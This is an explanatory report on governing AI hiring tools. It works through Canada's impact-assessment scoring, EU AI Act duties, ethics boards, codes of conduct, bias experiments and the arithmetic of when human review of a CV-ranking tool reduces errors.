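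As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, with 55 for data, 52 for impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation answers can add up to 77 points.

The raw score is the risk points as a percentage of 169, and it normally determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) 26% to 50%, Level III (high) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) 76% and above. However, if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it first deducts 15% of the raw score.

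Suppose the ministry's answers about the CV-ranking tool come to 93 risk points, or 55%, which is Level III. To earn the 15% deduction, the ministry needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. The deduction lowers the score to 0.85 × 55% = 46.75%, which moves the tool to Level II. With 61 points, the tool would stay at Level III.

Two published assessments show the rule in practice, though both used older forms with different totals. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported 54 risk points and 37 mitigation points for one system, and the deduction lowered its risk score to 46. The immigration department, IRCC (2023), reported 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points for one of its tools and received no deduction. Both systems were rated Level II.

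The level determines the department's further duties. The main ones are below.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who may take the final decision | The system | The system | Only a person | Only a person |
| Who approves the launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

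The row on experts follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other two rows follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the June 2025 amendment. For Levels III and IV, the draft kept the rules in the 2023 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that a person must still make the final decision at those levels. The draft also proposed recurring staff training at Level III and above.

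The difference between Levels II and III is large for applicants to the ministry. At Level III, a public servant has to make the final decision, but at Level II the directive would let the tool reject people by itself, as long as staff check its quality and can override it. A ministry that scores well on safeguards can therefore drop one of the most important ones, the final decision by a public servant.

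### How a department can game the score

The deduction has a sharp threshold that anyone filling in the form can aim for. Raising mitigation from 20 points to 61 brings no deduction, but one more point does, and that can lower the impact level. An older version of the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invited staff to use it as many times as they needed. Repeated use is sensible for a team improving its design, but it also lets a team find out which answers change the total.

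The points are also a poor guide to what a department has neglected. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scored zero for consultation but full marks for everything else would have 67 points, or 87%, and would still get the deduction.

The secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. This rule is prudent for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. A ministry that buys a CV-ranking tool and never finds out what data the vendor trained it on could end up with a lower raw score than one that asked.

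Outside reviewers are the main protection against such answers. They first compare the answers with the documents and confirm the level. Under the guide, if they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. But the department chooses the reviewers, can pay them, and may reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The deduction can also move a system down to Level I, since it reduces a raw score of 29% to 24.65%. Level I systems have no reviewer, so no reviewer would check whether such a system deserved the deduction.

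The damage is limited because the deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and a department that earns the deduction honestly has probably made its system safer. The secretariat could still keep the incentive without the risk by publishing the mitigation score separately and basing the level on the raw score alone.

### Four instruments compared

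Article 27 of the AI Act makes deployers responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty, like the others for Annex III systems, begins in December 2027. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which saves work but also makes it tempting to copy an assessment that describes a different group of people.

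In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to accompany the Framework Convention. Users first analyse the context to find out whether a system needs closer study. They then engage with stakeholders, rate the possible harms by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and draw up a mitigation plan. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, provides guidance for organisations of any kind on when to assess an AI system's impact on people and society and what to record.

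| Instrument | Who must do it | Who sees it | Whether it can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions about people | Everyone, before launch | Indirectly, if the senior official or the Treasury Board refuses approval |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems | The supervisory authority; for public authorities, also readers of a summary in an EU database | Not by itself; the deployer notifies the authority and needs no approval |
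| HUDERIA | Nobody, unless a state makes it compulsory | Whoever the state or the user decides | Only if the user or national law gives it that effect |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract demands it | Whoever the organisation decides | Only if management decides so |

Recruitment tools are high-risk under the AI Act, but Article 27 does not require a private employer, such as a warehouse company, to assess how a CV-ranking tool would affect fundamental rights. A town hall that bought the same tool would have to make that assessment.

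The warehouse company does have an older duty under the GDPR. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Such processing includes extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects. If a high risk remains after the planned measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing. This gives an outsider a stronger veto than any of the four instruments in the table, but the company itself judges how much risk remains. National rules also differ. *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* compared the official guidance in all 27 EU states and three neighbouring countries with the AI Act's high-risk uses, and found gaps and disagreements about when AI requires such an assessment.

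### Involving applicants and workers

None of these instruments gives the people affected a formal say in the decision. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their views only "where appropriate", the AI Act's preamble only encourages deployers to involve them, and Canada awards its ten points for consultation but does not require anyone to follow the advice.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) distinguishes four degrees of involvement, in which people are consulted, are included, collaborate or own the project. For the CV-ranking tool, these four degrees differ greatly in their costs and uses.

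Consultation could mean paying eight rejected applicants for an hour's interview each. This takes less than a week of someone's time and is nearly always worth it, because applicants know about harms the employer has not listed. A former carer would probably have mentioned career gaps at once. The employer should hold the interviews before it signs the contract, while it can still act on what it hears.

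Including people means bringing the same applicants and recruiters together several times to try the tool and criticise, for example, the wording of its explanations. This is worth their time only if the vendor will change the product or the employer can adjust it.

Collaboration gives participants a share in decisions. It is slow, but worthwhile when the question is about values. Engineers can measure how strongly a career gap affects the ranking, but they have no special authority on whether it should. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues showed in *WeBuildAI* (2019) that this is feasible. They worked with a food charity whose donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of their view of who should receive donations. The algorithm then counted each model's output as a vote on each delivery.

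Ownership, where those affected control the system, hardly fits hiring. Applicants compete with one another and mostly go their separate ways after the decision.

Workers are better organised, and in some countries they have real power. In Germany an employer needs the works council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, and since 2021 the law has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council could therefore insist that the CV-ranking tool ignore career gaps. But it represents current employees, whose interests may differ from applicants'.

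In practice, participants have rarely had this much influence. Delgado and colleagues examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects consulted people about limited aspects of a design, and few let them decide what the system was for or whether anyone should build it. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) reaches a similar judgement using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks participation by how much power citizens gain. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves and colleagues studied companies through 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts. The interviewees liked the idea of participation but described it as expensive, scattered across the company and hard to do without exploiting people. The interviews in the Delgado and Groves studies are too few to show how common these problems are, but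 companies have an obvious reason to ask for opinions while keeping control of the decision.

### Do organisations comply, and does it change anything?

Canada has the longest record with a compulsory AI assessment, but it is hard to tell what share of the required assessments departments have completed. Departments publish them on the Open Government Portal, which has assessments of tools for veterans' disability benefits, work permits and passports, and of a staffing pilot with the hiring-software company Knockri. In August 2024 the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration department. Other departments may have had fewer systems that required an assessment, or may have assessed a smaller share of them.

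Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the systems that should have been assessed. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2022) reported that more than 300 federal AI projects were documented in 2019–20, but not all of them fell under the directive. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in the government's first public AI register and found that 86% were for internal use. Many of these probably play no part in decisions about the public.

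Departments could once publish their assessments after launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended making publication compulsory before launch, and the 2023 amendment did so. One stated goal of the secretariat's 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance. The review proposed that a senior official in each department approve the assessment and sign a report confirming that the system meets the directive.

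The quality of the assessments is another problem. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary hearing that departments had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" but that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). So a team can answer every question without knowing whether its answers are good enough. The World Privacy Forum reported that teams with mixed expertise produced better assessments, and the secretariat also recommends such teams.

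The best close study of a published assessment is *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which examines a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications by risk, affecting how quickly officers deal with them. It compares the department's assessment, and the expert review of that assessment, with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited impact, but applicants could not tell how decisions were made and pieced together theories from one another's cases. They also suffered from the waiting and uncertainty, which affected their families and plans, and the assessment barely covered these harms.

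People who post on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and their posts cannot show that the sorting system caused a particular delay. But the study found a kind of harm missing from the form, and it did not need a representative sample to do that. A few interviews with applicants beforehand might have revealed it too.

Readers also have difficulty telling from published assessments whether the process changed a system. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final results. If departments published both sets of results, readers could see which risks had disappeared in between, but could not be sure the assessment was the reason.

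*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at Stanford in which researchers had to discuss the possible harms of their AI projects with a panel before they received funding. More than half of the participants said the process had influenced their project's design. These results are self-reported, and the panel, unlike most assessors, could delay funding.

In Amsterdam, checks before full use did end a project, according to an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* (2025). The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It tested the model for bias, corrected it and consulted a council that included welfare recipients. The council objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead. It had agreed to a trial on real applications, and the results could count against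 the project. In the trial, new bias appeared and the model worked no better than the existing process, so the city abandoned it late in 2023.

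## Assigning responsibility and training staff

An impact assessment ends with a list of measures, such as removing career gaps from the information the CV-ranking tool uses. These measures take effect only once the employer has made specific people responsible for carrying them out and others responsible for checking. The choice of people matters because some of them benefit from the tool. For example, it saves the employer's head of recruitment weeks of reading a year. If she is also the only person who judges whether the ranking is fair, admitting a problem would go against her own interest.

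### Four responsibilities for one risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a detailed scheme for dividing this work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models. The chapter does not bind the vendor or the employer in the CV-ranking case, but both can borrow from it. Commitment 8 splits managing a risk into four responsibilities (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

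| Responsibility | What it involves | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, watching them and conducting risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
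| Assurance | Telling the supervisory board whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The head of product owns the risk because she can change the product or withdraw it. If a separate safety department owned it, she could treat safety as somebody else's problem. The executive who monitors her has no products of his own, so he loses little if a launch is delayed. The auditor reports to the supervisory board and can criticise both of them.

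In smaller companies, one member of the supervisory board can take the place of the committee, and periodic reviews by that board can replace internal audit. Companies of every size that sign the Code promise that the people responsible will have enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against whistleblowers.

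Companies evidently needed help with the scheme. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide with a checklist. The guide concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification.

Banks have long used a similar division, known as the three lines of defence, in which business units own risks, a risk department monitors them and internal audit checks both. After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the model had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk officers had lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. However, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower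 Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, found that large American banks with stronger and more independent risk departments before the crisis ran less risk of extreme losses and did better during it, though cautious banks may simply have been more willing to hire strong risk officers. Both findings suggest that the standing of the person who monitors risk matters more than the existence of the post.

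### Who does what for the CV-ranking tool

The 2019 Guidelines contain an older table of roles that covers ordinary departments the Code leaves out. Top management discusses AI projects and decides what to do when others raise critical concerns. The legal or compliance department keeps internal policies up to date, developers record the results of the assessment list, and quality assurance checks those results and reports problems to more senior staff. Human resources handles training and the mix of people on design teams. Employers are most likely to forget the role of procurement, which checks trustworthiness before the organisation buys anything.

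Put together, the two schemes might give this division for the CV-ranking tool:

| Job | At the vendor | At the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of product | Head of recruitment |
| Support and monitoring | A compliance manager whose pay does not depend on sales | A compliance officer outside the recruitment department |
| Assurance | An outside auditor, once a year | An outside auditor, once a year |
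| Oversight | One named member of the supervisory board | One named member of the supervisory board |
| Purchasing | Checks the data and models the vendor buys in | Rejects any tool without test results by age and sex |
| Training and team | Human resources | Human resources |

Suppose the employer's compliance officer has a recruiter read a random sample of a hundred CVs that the tool ranked too low for anyone to see, and eight of the applicants deserved an interview. The head of recruitment has to respond within two weeks, perhaps by having her staff read the top hundred CVs for each vacancy instead of the top fifty. The vendor's head of product has to find out why the tool ranked the eight so low. At the end of the year, the auditor checks that the sample was random and that the head of recruitment responded. If she refuses to act, the compliance officer takes the matter to the board member.

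Responsibility is most likely to be unclear between the vendor and the employer, because the vendor can blame the employer for reading only fifty CVs and the employer can blame the vendor for the ranking. Their contract should therefore state who investigates which kind of fault, and how quickly. A similar problem can arise if the vendor builds its tool on another company's model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the vendor and that company to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help the vendor will get.

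Outsiders can see such a division only if the company publishes it, and a published version can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of AI companies, including the Emirati company G42. G42's policy names a governance board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the company's top lawyer. The policy scored 25% on having an executive risk officer, because it mentions related roles, and 0% on having a committee that advises management on risk. Another grader might have counted the governance board as that committee. The grades also apply only to the document, so a company could get full marks even if everyone there ignored its risk officer.

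An internal auditor can see more than someone who only reads documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal audit can cover the model, the products built on it and the company's governance, and can keep up as they change. But the company employs the auditor, so she can criticise the chief executive safely only if the supervisory board decides on her appointment and pay.

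### Responsibility without authority

Technology companies have employed specialists in AI ethics for years, often without giving them any power over products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics, mostly in technology companies. They also observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They found that colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff, but the way the companies worked made the staff's job difficult.

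Launch dates took priority over ethics reviews. Product managers controlled schedules and budgets, and their teams often asked for a review after the model was trained and the launch was close. A serious objection at that point would delay the launch, so the team had a reason to ignore it. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined projects at the design stage.

Ethics staff also struggled because companies judged teams by revenue or user numbers, and they had no comparable figure to offer. One interviewee, an intern, had to find proof that leaving a platform as it was would cost the company more than slowing it down, but he saw none while he was there. Engineers who tried fairness software asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

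Frequent reorganisations did further damage. Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships, and each reorganisation broke some of them. The same intern, for example, had three bosses in three months.

As a result, staff who objected took a personal risk. One man left his company because he expected to discover a fault just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up. Several interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised groups bore more of this risk. Some staff avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams "make a better product". That tactic works for faults that also hurt sales, but it works less well for the CV-ranking tool because the people it harms are not the customers.

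Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the study cannot show how common each obstacle is. One interview with someone outside the ethics staff does support the staff's account. A director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced at the company, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

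A later, larger review had similar findings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published from 2019 to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so little of this evidence comes from outside the West.

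Most advice is also written for enthusiasts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that many employees now have responsible AI (RAI) duties they did not seek, and that methods developed for committed colleagues may not work for them. The vendor's compliance manager would therefore do well to rely on rules that apply to everyone. For example, no version of the tool goes to customers until she has signed the test results, and the review happens both before training and before release.

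### Ethics boards

An ethics board is a group, usually including outside members, that reviews an organisation's projects and advises or decides on them. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out options for a board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision-making and resources.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The dispute was about membership, but the council also had few safeguards. Google alone had chosen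 its members, could dissolve it at will, and had promised only to consider its advice.

Axon, an American company that makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. A year later the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for women and people of colour. Axon agreed not to sell cameras with face recognition for the time being.

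In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings, although board members had asked it to hold back. Nine of them resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked after the vote had failed, but members can resign only once, and the threat depends on newspapers taking an interest. The board's earlier success against face recognition did not last indefinitely either, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with the technology in December 2025.

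Formal authority does not guarantee that a decision will last. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had lacked support from staff and investors, and they never gave a convincing public explanation.

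An employer that fills ten vacancies a year hardly needs its own ethics board. The vendor, whose tool may rank applicants for hundreds of employers, has more reason to set one up.

| Choice | A board that is easy to ignore | A stronger board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Managers and academics whom the vendor picks | An employment lawyer, a statistician, and people chosen by a trade union and a carers' association |
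| Information | Slides from the product team | The right to read complaints and order tests |
| Power | Advice to the head of product | A veto on new versions, which the directors can override only by publishing their reasons |
| Protection | The vendor can dismiss anyone at any time | Fixed terms of three years, and removal only for misconduct |

A fair argument against an absolute veto is that board members do not bear the losses if they block a good product, while the directors remain legally responsible for the company. Letting the directors override the veto, but only in public, meets most of this objection. The board's right to information probably matters just as much as the veto. A board that sees only slides will not learn that the tool ranks carers low, so it will never use its veto.

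### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct is cheaper than a board. The vendor writes down how its staff should behave, publishes the text and perhaps asks new employees to sign it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether such a text influences decisions, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing.

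The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting user data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. Most of the situations were based on dilemmas that programmers had described online.

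The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals with the code and 21 of the 56 without it were willing to write the cheating software.

The experiment could have missed a real benefit from codes. With about fifty professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect, a difference of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points in a given situation. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested the text of the code against a general appeal. Participants also could not lose their jobs over their answers. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions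 when a code was present, and two that found no effect. It is reasonable to conclude that showing developers a general code does little by itself, but the experiment did not test the effect of a code that a company enforces.

None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the vendor could reasonably begin its training with a real case of a hiring tool that went wrong and cover the list of values later.

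The vendor's code of conduct is more useful when it contains promises that others can check and enforce. "We treat applicants fairly" is too vague for the employer to do either. If the vendor promises never to infer an applicant's age, the employer can copy that promise into the contract, along with the right to test the tool and to cancel if the vendor breaks the promise.

### Better data, reminders and diverse teams

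Controlled experiments on people who build AI are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two among 161 studies. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment especially relevant to hiring, in which about 400 engineers built algorithms that judged people from job applications.

Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a university, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. Each had to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details like those on an application form. The researchers knew the true scores because the people had taken a large international test of adult skills. The engineers applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions.

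The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first received flawed training data, which, as Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) specified when they registered the trial, was skewed against women.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short paper, free of jargon, on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

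Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. To measure discrimination directly, they had the algorithms judge pairs of people who were identical except for their sex.

Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Engineers with better data produced less biased algorithms, and about a third of that benefit came from their working longer and responding more to rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but hardly reduced bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

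For the vendor, this is an argument for spending on data before awareness campaigns. If it does issue technical guidance, someone has to check that engineers understood and applied it. But the experiment had true scores for everyone, which the vendor lacks because an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

The same experiment is also relevant to diverse design teams, one of the eight non-technical methods in the 2019 Guidelines. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make the same mistakes, so averaging predictions from a man's and a woman's algorithms improved accuracy.

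Averaging two algorithms' predictions reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each algorithm typically misses the true score by 10 points, which is an error variance of 10² = 100. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two predictions has an error variance of 100 × (1 + ρ)/2. With unrelated errors (ρ = 0) this is 50, a typical miss of about 7 points. With ρ = 0.6 it is 80, a typical miss of about 9 points. Averaging does not reduce an error that both algorithms share, such as rating women five points too low.

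The finding supports mixed teams for a specific purpose, and only if members work separately before they combine their results. It does not justify hiring one woman and expecting her to remove the bias from a tool designed by five men. The experiment also did not test the most common argument for diversity, that people with different lives notice different harms. For example, a developer who has cared for a sick parent might ask at the first meeting how the tool treats career gaps. Such questions could be valuable, but no trial of this size has measured their effect.

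### Ethics teaching and the AI literacy duty

Evaluations of ethics teaching for computer scientists mostly measure attitudes. For example, Diane Horton and colleagues found in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022) that students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with it after such lessons. Greater interest and confidence don't prove that these students would later delay a product over an ethical concern.

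Teaching can change behaviour, at least for a while. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to a lesson on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined receipts from campus restaurants. The share of meals with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. These students could choose their lunch freely, but an engineer who wants to stop a launch needs her manager's consent, so the same lesson might have less effect at work.

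Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required some staff training since February 2025. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems of every risk level, so it already covers both companies in the CV-ranking case. The original wording, in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. AI literacy means, roughly, the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

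An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), weakened this requirement. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, how the system will be used and on whom. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states sit, must recommend common objectives. One reason the legislators gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies.

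The AI literacy duty is still binding. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a result, and notes that the Council had wanted a purely voluntary rule. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes AI literacy as "mandatory but measured". An employer breaks the law if it gives its recruiters no guidance on the CV-ranking tool, but may well comply by showing them a suitable one-hour video, regardless of how much they learn.

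The employer can use a simple test to check whether the course works. Before and after the course, each recruiter judges twenty old CVs with scores from the tool, five of which the compliance officer has changed to be wrong. If recruiters catch one of the five wrong scores before the course and three afterwards, they have probably learned something. The officer also has to count how often they overrule the fifteen correct scores, because a recruiter who has only learned to distrust the tool would also catch all five wrong ones.

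## Organising human oversight that changes decisions

Human oversight is the measure lawmakers and vendors most often offer to protect human agency, but they less often check whether it makes decisions better or worse. For example, training recruiters who use a CV-ranking tool helps applicants only if the recruiters can overrule the tool and do so in the right cases.

### Approval, monitoring and command

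*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the overseer. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results. The 2019 Guidelines also describe a "human in command", who can decide whether, when and how to use the system.

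If a recruiter has to approve every ranking, a person reads each application. But at three minutes per CV, 2,000 applications take 100 hours, which is much of the time the employer bought the tool to save. Monitoring takes less time because the recruiter checks only the rankings the tool marks as doubtful, but she misses errors that trigger no warning. Command lets someone like the head of recruitment limit the tool to office jobs or switch it off. It is the best remedy for a fault that affects thousands of rankings, such as low scores for carers, which a recruiter may not notice in any single CV.

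An employer usually needs three kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a system that scores video interviews. A hiring manager checks individual applicants and gets a warning when poor sound has probably spoiled the transcript. A technician watches whether scores shift for particular groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Both the technician and the officer can stop the scoring. Writing down who did what exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

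### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, obliges providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. For recruitment tools the duty begins in December 2027. The vendor can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

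- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular case
- halt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act requires separate confirmation by two competent people only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

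The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use, so someone at the employer needs the power to switch the tool off.

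Adding a reviewer does not exempt a tool from these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

The Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can establish that the tool has a stop button and that the employer has named an overseer, but only an experiment can show whether the overseer notices when to press the button.

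### When review reduces errors

Suppose a recruiter checks 1,000 of the tool's rankings, of which 100 are wrong, either rejecting an applicant whose application should be read or the reverse. She corrects 20% of the wrong rankings, which removes 20 errors, but she also overrules 3% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 27. That leaves 100 − 20 + 27 = 107 errors, so the employer has paid for 50 hours of work and has seven more errors than before.

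Let *e* be the share of rankings that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong rankings the recruiter corrects and *s* the share of correct rankings she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently if *e* is greater than *s* / (*s* + *c*). Her threshold is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 13%. Only 10% of the tool's rankings are wrong, so her review adds errors. To break even, she would have to correct 27% of the wrong rankings or spoil no more than 2.2% of the correct ones.

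| Case | Errors before | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter checks all 1,000 rankings | 100 | 20 | 27 | 107 |
| She does the same with a worse tool | 200 | 40 | 24 | 184 |
| A better recruiter corrects 50% and spoils 1% | 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| The first recruiter checks only 150 doubtful rankings, 50 of them wrong | 100 | 10 | 3 | 93 |

A recruiter who improved on the rankings of last year's tool may therefore make its rankings worse once the vendor has made the tool more accurate. Judging by the last row, one remedy is to have the recruiter check fewer rankings. If the tool can identify which ones are doubtful, checking 150 of those does more good than checking all 1,000.

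The number of times the reviewer overrules the tool is a poor measure of the quality of her review. In the first case, she was right in only 20 of her 47 overrides. When there are only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

Some errors also matter more than others. If most of her 20 corrections save a good applicant from rejection, and most of her 27 mistakes only add a weak CV to the reading pile, the review may be worth having even though it increases the total number of errors. The employer should therefore count wrongly rejected applicants separately from wrongly accepted ones. It should also record the hours spent on review, so that it can compare them with the cost of improving the tool. The better recruiter in the table prevents 41 errors in 50 hours, or one every 73 minutes.

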